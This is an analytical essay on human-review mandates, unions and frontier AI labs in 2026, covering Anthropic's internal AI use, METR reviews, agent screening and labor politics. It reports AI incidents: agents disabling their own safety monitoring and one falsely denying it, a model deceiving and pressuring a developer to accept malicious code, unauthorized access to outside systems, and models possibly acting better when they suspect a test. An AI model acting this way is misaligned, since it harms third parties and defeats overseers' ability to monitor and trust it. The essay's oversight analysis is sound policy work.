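In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September. Each engineer was also contributing over 45 times as much code as in 2024, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026).

Both figures are based on the amount of code, which is easy to measure but is weak evidence of who made the decisions. If an engineer spends a morning working out what to build and Claude then writes all 2,000 lines of it, Claude gets credit for the whole program.

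A second measure is meant to capture who makes the decisions. For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, Anthropic had its own models rate AI's role in its research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from 1 percent in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

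A model may misjudge who made the important decisions, especially if they were made in a conversation it never saw. Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators verify such figures from inside the company.

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's staff guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could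 help other developers.

If Anthropic's old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits the company's own view in August, summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

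People still take part in this work, but they can't check most of it. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screened every action, more than a billion in total, before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000.

At that volume, the screening has to be automatic. If people approved a billion actions at eight seconds each, the pace in Yan's experiment, the work would take 2.2 million hours, or nearly 14,000 people working full time for a month. Eleven people could review just the blocked actions, of which there were about 21,000, in a month at five minutes per action.

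But those 11 people would never see the harmful actions that the screening missed. If one in 100,000 allowed actions was harmful, about 10,000 harmful actions would go through in a month. A random check of 1,000 allowed actions would have only a 1 percent chance of including any of them.

People have more influence over the code itself. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. But Anthropic chose to have a human in the loop here, and may decide that the delay is no longer acceptable.

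### Labor rules inside an AI company

None of the rules that unions have won appears to require a person to take part in the training, testing or internal use of a frontier model, but several apply to AI companies in other ways.

SB 947 binds an AI company only as an employer, for example when it fires engineers based on a score. The law would not apply if the same company let an agent redesign its training software, because the agent is not deciding whether to discipline or dismiss an employee.

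The company also has no duties under SB 947 when it sells a scoring tool to another employer. The customer must corroborate the score and, if the worker asks, describe the data behind it. Customers may therefore demand better records in their contracts with the developer, which could improve the product.

Other mandates affect peripheral parts of an AI company's work. California's customer service law could require a developer to put a person on its support line. In Europe, the Platform Work Directive covers online work as well as driving and delivery, so it can protect people who label training data through a platform. It would require a human to decide whether to close a labeler's account, but not whether the model trained on those labels was safe to use.

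California addresses frontier models in separate laws, including SB 53 and SB 813, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and SB 813 creates a framework for independent safety assessments.

### The incidents of 2026

A more useful test is whether a mandate would have applied when something went wrong. None of the labor mandates covered the incidents below. SB 1011 would not have covered them either, because it concerned California's gas and electric utilities. But a legislature could adapt the wording of its April version, which would have required human approval before an AI took an action that could foreseeably injure someone or cause an outage. A version for AI developers might require approval before an agent entered an outside system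 or changed a safety control.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) in Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The adapted rule would have applied to this breach, but it would have worked only if OpenAI's systems had recognized that the agent was about to enter someone else's portal and paused it until a person responded. The rule would therefore depend on a technical barrier, and a barrier that reliably stopped such actions would prevent most of the harm even if nobody was on duty to approve exceptions. A review rule also wouldn't have addressed the three months of silence, which is a matter for incident reporting.

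OpenAI described two other cases in October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might have been too persistent in a benign way, but it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases are the best argument for a rule like SB 1011's. Changes to monitoring are presumably rarer than ordinary edits, so a reviewer could give each one proper attention, and the controls that need protection are fairly easy to specify in advance. The rule would have to require approval for the specific change, because the agents had treated a general instruction as enough. The false denial also shows why the April version's condition on information matters. A reviewer who relied on the agent's account would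 have been misled, so she would need a record that the agent couldn't alter.

Another incident happened outside an AI company, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards that normally limit the model's cyber abilities were off.

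In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project by deceiving and pressuring the developer who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. The developer was in effect a human in the loop, because the code needed their approval. The AI system itself was trying to change the reviewer's decision, whereas mandates generally assume that the reviewer's problem is inattention or a demanding boss.

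A rule like SB 1011's would have helped only if it applied to testers as well as developers. Even then, it might have spoiled the test, because an evaluator who wants to know what an agent does by itself can't stop it for approval at every step. Cutting the exercise off from the internet would have protected outsiders while interfering much less with the experiment, and the institute no longer enables access by default.

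Newer Claude models behaved better when the institute repeated the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether training had improved the models or they behaved well because they suspected a test. If they suspected a test, a reviewer who openly watches an agent could see better conduct than the agent shows unwatched.

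Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during the company's own evaluations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave Claude access to the open internet.

Even with plenty of time and the authority to override the model, a person approving each step would probably have believed the same thing and let it continue. Similarly, better operators at Three Mile Island could not have made up for the faulty instruments.

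Review after the event was also slow. Anthropic did not identify one of the four incidents, which took place in January 2026, until August. A scan of roughly 141,000 records had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million records. The first stage of that search flagged 9.2 million, which Claude examined. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 80 years of full-time work. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity, but people can now conduct such a search only by trusting an AI system to read most of the material.

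### What currently keeps the risk low

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. Its reasons are that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst results if the first two reasons turned out to be wrong.

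Labor mandates have concentrated on customers' use of AI. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from that use less likely than harm from its own internal use, at least for the less pervasive kinds of misalignment. It considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or to training meant to align the models. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version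 also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

The models' limited capability is only a temporary protection, because the companies are working to make them more capable. METR's other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. If the models keep improving at twice the old rate, safety will soon depend more on safeguards.

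Human review could be one of those safeguards. It would help most with a few decisions that people can examine slowly, such as whether to give a new model access to the company's own systems. Anthropic already has a review process before internal deployment. Human review would help much less with the billion small actions. Experiments on accidental errors give little reason to expect that reviewers would notice actions a capable model had tried to hide.

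### Revenue and internal use

The mandates might still affect frontier development indirectly by reducing the revenue that pays for it. So far, any such effect is hard to see. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

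If mandates affected a tenth of a developer's sales and cut those sales by half, the developer would lose 5 percent of its revenue. At OpenAI's recent growth rate, it would make up the loss in about two and a half weeks.

The mandates also don't cover the largest market, software development, which made up more than a third of Claude's use in 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. No mandate described here requires a human programmer. Education accounted for about 12 percent of use, but California's law on school employees lets teachers use AI as much as they like.

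The effect could grow if unions won strict rules across most office work. Investors fund AI companies because of what they expect AI to earn, and much of that expected income comes from replacing labor. A credible prospect of such rules might therefore reduce investment before any took effect. But the money at stake would also give developers a much stronger reason to fight the rules, as the gradual disempowerment argument implies.

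Limits on sales could also push companies toward internal use. A developer that has already paid for its chips will want to keep them in use, and it can run experiments on any that aren't serving hospitals.

No study appears to have measured this effect, but its likely size is easy to estimate. If a company split its computing power equally between customers and research, a 5 percent fall in customers' use would give research 5 percent more. The gain would probably be temporary, because lower revenue would leave the company less money for new chips. A mandate could therefore speed up research slightly at first and slow it slightly later.

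The purpose of the additional research would matter as well as the amount. Soni reports that about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. The company calls this figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. If the freed computing power were divided the same way, most of it would go toward stronger models.

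Developers have a strong reason to use their best models internally regardless of labor law. A model that speeds up research helps a company stay ahead of competitors, even when every customer is free to buy it. Labor mandates are therefore unlikely to be a major cause of internal deployment. Regulators could check this by tracking how companies divide their computing power, which Anthropic describes as one of the easier parts of AI development to verify.

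### Borrowed wording and critical infrastructure

There is some evidence that labor laws and frontier AI laws develop together. State senator McNerney wrote SB 813 as well as SB 947 and SB 1011. A legislator who has spent months arguing over what a reviewer needs can draw on that experience in a bill about AI developers.

The order of events is evidence against the stronger claim that California's AI safety rules depended on the labor mandates. The state adopted SB 53 in 2025, before the main labor laws of 2026, so it didn't need them as a precedent. SB 813 also uses independent assessment, which is a different method from putting a person in the loop. In September 2026, before he signed SB 947, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had vetoed tougher safety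 rules two years earlier.

SB 1011's four conditions for reviewers are probably the part of the labor bills most worth borrowing. A safety researcher who wants to delay a model launch needs expertise, time, information and protection from an impatient manager, just as a utility's reviewer does. The conditions apply whether the system gives scores or takes actions, so they avoid the main defect in SB 947's definitions. However, legislators removed them from SB 1011, which makes the bill a weak precedent.

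Legislation may also move too slowly. SB 947 will take effect in July 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, less than a year away. That forecast could easily be wrong, but testing a rule on personnel departments first and then adapting it for frontier models takes years.

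Controls on critical infrastructure offer a more direct benefit. A utility that requires human approval before AI reconfigures part of the grid limits the damage from a faulty model, even if the model's developer had no suitable safeguards.

The mandates would protect less against a model that escapes or attacks from outside. A rule for utilities applies to the AI they deploy, and an intruding agent would not submit its actions to the utility's reviewer. The rule might still help if the utility enforced approval through separate equipment that no software could bypass. Utilities could also require that the agents they buy pause safely and keep complete records, and developers might then use the same features in their own companies. California has not enacted SB 1011, so these effects are still hypothetical.

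### Unions among AI company staff

Unions can reach frontier development most directly by organizing the people who do it. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's strongest models, has an active union drive in London. On November 12, 2026, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The unions said management had ignored the staff's concerns. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and respected employees' right to decide.

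According to Bot Mutiny, about 1,000 staff in "product-focused" roles are eligible. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on December 1 that a vote was coming soon and that the union would represent 1,200 people. The difference might matter for control of frontier models, because a union of product staff would have less influence over the training of new models than one that included researchers.

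Another union, Prospect, has gained access to Google's UK offices, including the one at King's Cross in London. A new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). The agreement lets Prospect speak to employees about joining (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*), but it doesn't require Google to negotiate with the union.

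DeepMind's organizers want a contract that would let employees refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology for automated killing or mass surveillance. Their main concern is how governments and armies use AI. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind over its current military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI catastrophe, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

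A right-to-refuse clause could cover a dangerous experiment if it were broad enough, but it would protect the employee's conscience more reliably than it would stop the project. Suppose a project needs 20 engineers and 200 have the right skills. If 60 refuse, the company can still choose from 140. The clause would stop the work only if nearly everyone refused, or if those who refused had knowledge the others lacked.

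AI may also weaken this form of pressure, because a strike by researchers delays the company less each time Claude takes over part of the research. The gradual disempowerment predicted for society could appear first inside AI companies, where staff are helping to automate their own work. For now, the bottleneck in code review gives some employees more power, because the agents' output piles up when reviewers stop work, but they will keep that power only as long as the company insists on human review.

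Employees have also acted together without a union. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to create technical and legal means of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. This request is much closer to the problem of loss of control than anything in the DeepMind campaign, but it gave the signatories no power over their employers.

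A union contract could require a named employee to approve any weakening of safety monitoring, and protect that person from being fired for refusing. It might also require the company to notify the union before letting a new model direct research, as Politico's contract requires notice to journalists of new tools. No AI developer appears to have agreed to such a clause, and DeepMind's organizers must first win a vote.

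## What workers and unions say they want from human control

Unions have few members in the jobs closest to AI development. In 2025 they represented 4.4 percent of American workers in computer occupations, compared with 11.2 percent of all workers, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Pressure from organized labor on frontier development would therefore have to come mostly from unions of teachers, nurses, drivers and builders. Polls and public statements give some idea of whether these groups want control over AI in general or only over its use in their own jobs.

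### The AFL-CIO poll

On May 12, 2026, the AFL-CIO released a poll by David Binder Research. According to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, 95 percent of respondents wanted to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on any issue that affects individual workers and their employment. The AFL-CIO's press release, *New Polling*, gives no separate figure for this question but says that more than nine in ten respondents supported most of the protections in the poll.

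Reports differ on the sample size. People's World gives 1,164 registered voters, including an oversample of 364 union members, and a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives 1,588 respondents. The margin fits the smaller number, because a simple random sample of 1,588 would have a margin of about 2.5 points. The AFL-CIO describes the respondents as "working people", but registered voters include retirees and exclude many working immigrants.

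The extra union members can't explain the 95 percent result. Even if the pollster had not weighted the sample and all 364 had agreed, about 93 percent of the other 800 respondents would also have had to agree.

The wording probably matters more. The question, as People's World reports it, includes nothing about cost or delay, and few people would say they want software to make the final decision to fire them. Almost as many respondents, 94 percent, wanted to fight AI-generated misinformation. A separate poll by the AFL-CIO and Data for Progress found lower support for human oversight, at 79 percent, according to The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*. Differences in wording or in the people surveyed could explain the gap.

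The 95 percent figure is good evidence that review rules such as SB 947 are popular. We can infer little from it about views on frontier development, because the question concerned decisions about employees. The closest item was a proposal to give workers a say in how companies design and develop technology for their work. It had 85 percent support, but it covers only the tools that workers will use themselves.

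### Other polls and the missing price

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, asked 1,004 likely voters a broader question. More than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI systems and rejected "fast-and-loose development" (*New Poll*, 2026). Respondents chose between opposing statements, which is a harder test than agreeing with one proposal after another. But the result can depend on how attractive the sponsor makes the other statement, and the institute has a position to promote.

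Polls by organizations with less at stake show pessimism about AI more clearly than a wish to stop it. In a Milken/Harris poll reported by Fortune (2026), 27 percent of workers expected to be better off in five years, compared with 68 percent of business leaders. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) cites a Deloitte study in which 77 percent of early-career workers thought AI would improve the quality of their jobs, while 55 percent worried that it might weaken skills such as writing.

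*Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of AI data centers in their area. This may be the best independent evidence of public support for slowing AI, but it is indirect. Some opponents want less AI, while others are worried about noise, water or electricity bills and would accept a data center in another town.

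None of these pollsters appears to have asked what people would give up for human control. They could ask robotaxi passengers whether they would pay the extra $10 a trip that a safety monitor cost in the earlier example. Support would presumably fall, but nobody can tell from the existing figures whether it would fall to 80 percent or 30 percent.

Unions face this kind of trade-off when a limit on AI would reduce work for their own members. Their response to a proposed halt on data centers shows how quickly agreement can break down.

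### What unions ask for in writing

Union documents are more specific than poll answers. *A First Look at Labor's AI Values* (Khan and Feng, 2025), a UC Berkeley Labor Center report, identifies recurring values in 17 statements, resolutions and sets of principles from 15 unions and other worker organizations. Khan and Feng describe the report as their own interpretation, so another reader might group the same demands differently.

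The documents called for limits on harmful uses of AI, including a rule that people rather than algorithms make important decisions about hiring, firing and promotion. None called for an outright ban on AI. They also called for the right to bargain over whether, when and how an employer introduces a technology, and for a role in designing it. A third common aim was for AI to improve jobs and for workers to share in the gains from higher productivity.

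Many of the organizations also raised concerns beyond the workplace, about the environment, inequality and threats to democracy. The concerns about inequality and democracy overlap with worries about gradual disempowerment. But the documents predate the AI incidents of 2026, and escaping or deceptive AI systems were not among their main themes.

The demand for a role in design could reach further into AI companies than a review rule does. UNITE HERE, a union of hotel and restaurant workers, wants frontline staff to help develop and introduce technology, according to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology*. Housekeepers, for example, would probably help design the software that schedules their rooms, though it may run on a general-purpose model whose training they never influenced.

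### Senator Sanders and the calls for a pause

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed new safeguards. They wanted to slow AI development so that democratic oversight could catch up, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

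The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, combines fears about AI with ordinary labor demands. Its findings cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Before data center construction could resume, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products, adopt policies to prevent job losses, and ensure that new data centers created union jobs at prevailing wages.

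This bill would affect frontier development far more than any human-in-the-loop mandate that unions have won, because developers need data centers to train larger models. But it would leave existing facilities running. It would require approval before a product's release, so a developer might avoid needing approval by keeping a model for internal use.

In April, leaders of several large unions joined Sanders at a press conference. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous", according to Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reported that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), wanted the government to ensure that "the human being is in charge of society". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers spoke of workers getting their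 "fair share" of the profits.

Most of these speakers did not endorse slowing AI as a whole. According to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), only the leaders of National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants did so explicitly. Of the two unions, only the nurses' formally endorsed the bill. Weingarten said in May that the AFT did not support a moratorium but was calling for protections and safeguards and deferring to the AFL-CIO.

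Senator Sanders went further on September 3, when he proposed a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence in *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026). He defined superintelligence as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. He cited the OpenAI incident in which agents bypassed restrictions on internet access. His reasons were about loss of control, but his proposal doesn't show what his union allies want.

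Weingarten's own statement of December 1 is better evidence. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026), she called for a ban on recursive self-improvement and for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks, until independently verified safeguards are in place. Both demands would cover work inside AI companies, and no rule reserving tasks for teachers would achieve either.

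It is less clear how far the AFT's nearly two million members share this aim, or what the union would do to secure it. Making a public call requires much less sacrifice than striking or losing a partnership. Other unions have different priorities. In September, entertainment unions urged the public to focus on the harm AI was already doing rather than on warnings about human extinction, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026).

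### Unions that want AI to go ahead

The AFT continues to train teachers to use AI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to give its National Academy for AI Instruction a combined $23 million over five years, Mills Rodrigo reported that year. Some labor activists and rank-and-file members have criticized the project, according to The Real News Network. Weingarten's position is consistent if the pause applies to dangerous new systems and the training uses existing ones. But the union could lose this funding in a dispute with the companies.

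Construction unions have a more direct interest in the growth of AI. Spending on private nonresidential construction other than data centers fell nearly 8 percent between June 2025 and June 2026, Mills Rodrigo reports. In Northern Virginia, data center work has given electricians in Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) longer hours and allowed the local to take on hundreds of apprentices. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and a labor agreement for an Oracle and OpenAI data center in Michigan in April.

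These unions defend data centers in public, often more bluntly than the companies do, according to Fortune (2026). The IBEW asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction. At its June convention, the AFL-CIO demanded union labor on data center projects and stronger rules on AI at work. Leaders there also said they didn't support a moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

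The AFL-CIO can easily unite its 65 unions behind human review of firings, which takes no work from electricians. A halt to data center construction would help some members' causes but take work from others. The federation is therefore likely to keep favoring rules on how employers use AI over limits on how much AI companies build. Members who would lose work might also resist a real pause in frontier development, since developers would presumably need fewer new data centers.

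The construction unions could also ask for safeguards. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that growing opposition to AI puts them in a good position to make demands about safety, job protection and profits. An AI company that needs electricians and political support might accept an outside safety review as a condition of a construction agreement, but the deals announced so far concern jobs and training.

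Elsewhere, unions accept AI if they have a say in it. Workers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, won a contract under which AI must support workers, not replace them, and management must negotiate before introducing new tools. The National Domestic Workers Alliance, which is not a conventional union, built its own AI assistant to advise members on their rights. These cases fit the Roosevelt Institute's conclusion that workers mainly resist AI being introduced without their input.

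### What unions might trade away

A union's motive doesn't determine what its rule will do. Neighbors who block a data center over their electricity bills reduce the computing power available for training AI, whether or not they worry about losing control of it. Supporters of the Minneapolis ordinance mainly wanted to protect drivers' jobs, but requiring a monitor in every car would still have slowed the spread of robotaxis. Safety motives don't guarantee success either, as Uber's crash in Tempe showed.

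A union's reasons for wanting a rule matter more when an employer offers something in return for dropping it. Peter Finn of the Teamsters told Mills Rodrigo that his union would "stand up" to automation meant only to cut labor costs, with no "sharing of the prosperity" it creates. This suggests that a large enough share might change the union's position. In its principles, the AFL-CIO likewise asks for advance notice, income support and retraining if AI displaces workers, which are terms for managing job losses as well as preventing them.

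Suppose a robotaxi monitor earns $20 an hour, or about $40,000 a year. The company could pay her $25,000 a year to give up the job and still save $15,000. If the union aims to protect her income, it may find that offer attractive, especially if she can find other work. Passengers and pedestrians would lose whatever protection she provided, and they would have no part in the negotiation.

In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted labor-saving machinery, and in return employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. AI agents could give employers a reason to propose similar deals in offices.

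Some unions accept the use of AI in exchange for pay but keep control over how it is used. In 2025, video game performers in the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won better pay and a requirement that companies get informed consent before using a digital replica. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, according to the Roosevelt Institute. A company that has paid for a replica can therefore lose the use of it when the union most needs leverage.

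Unions that care about safety may still trade away the conditions that make human review effective. Employers have to pay for time to examine each case, independent information and regular tests, but union members may value these less than a raise or a guarantee against layoffs. A union might keep the reviewer's job but give up the limit on her caseload. The contract would still require a human reviewer, but she would be less likely to notice an error.

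Nurses have stronger reasons to resist such a trade because they see the patients a bad recommendation could injure. In a 2024 National Nurses United survey of more than 2,300 nurses, over 60 percent did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI, according to the Roosevelt Institute. Respondents to a union's survey may not represent all nurses, and this result does not show how much pay they would give up for safer software.

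A legislature that wants human review to protect the public could pass a law that bars unions and employers from waiving it but leaves them free to negotiate over pay. SB 947 instead lets unions waive human review by contract.
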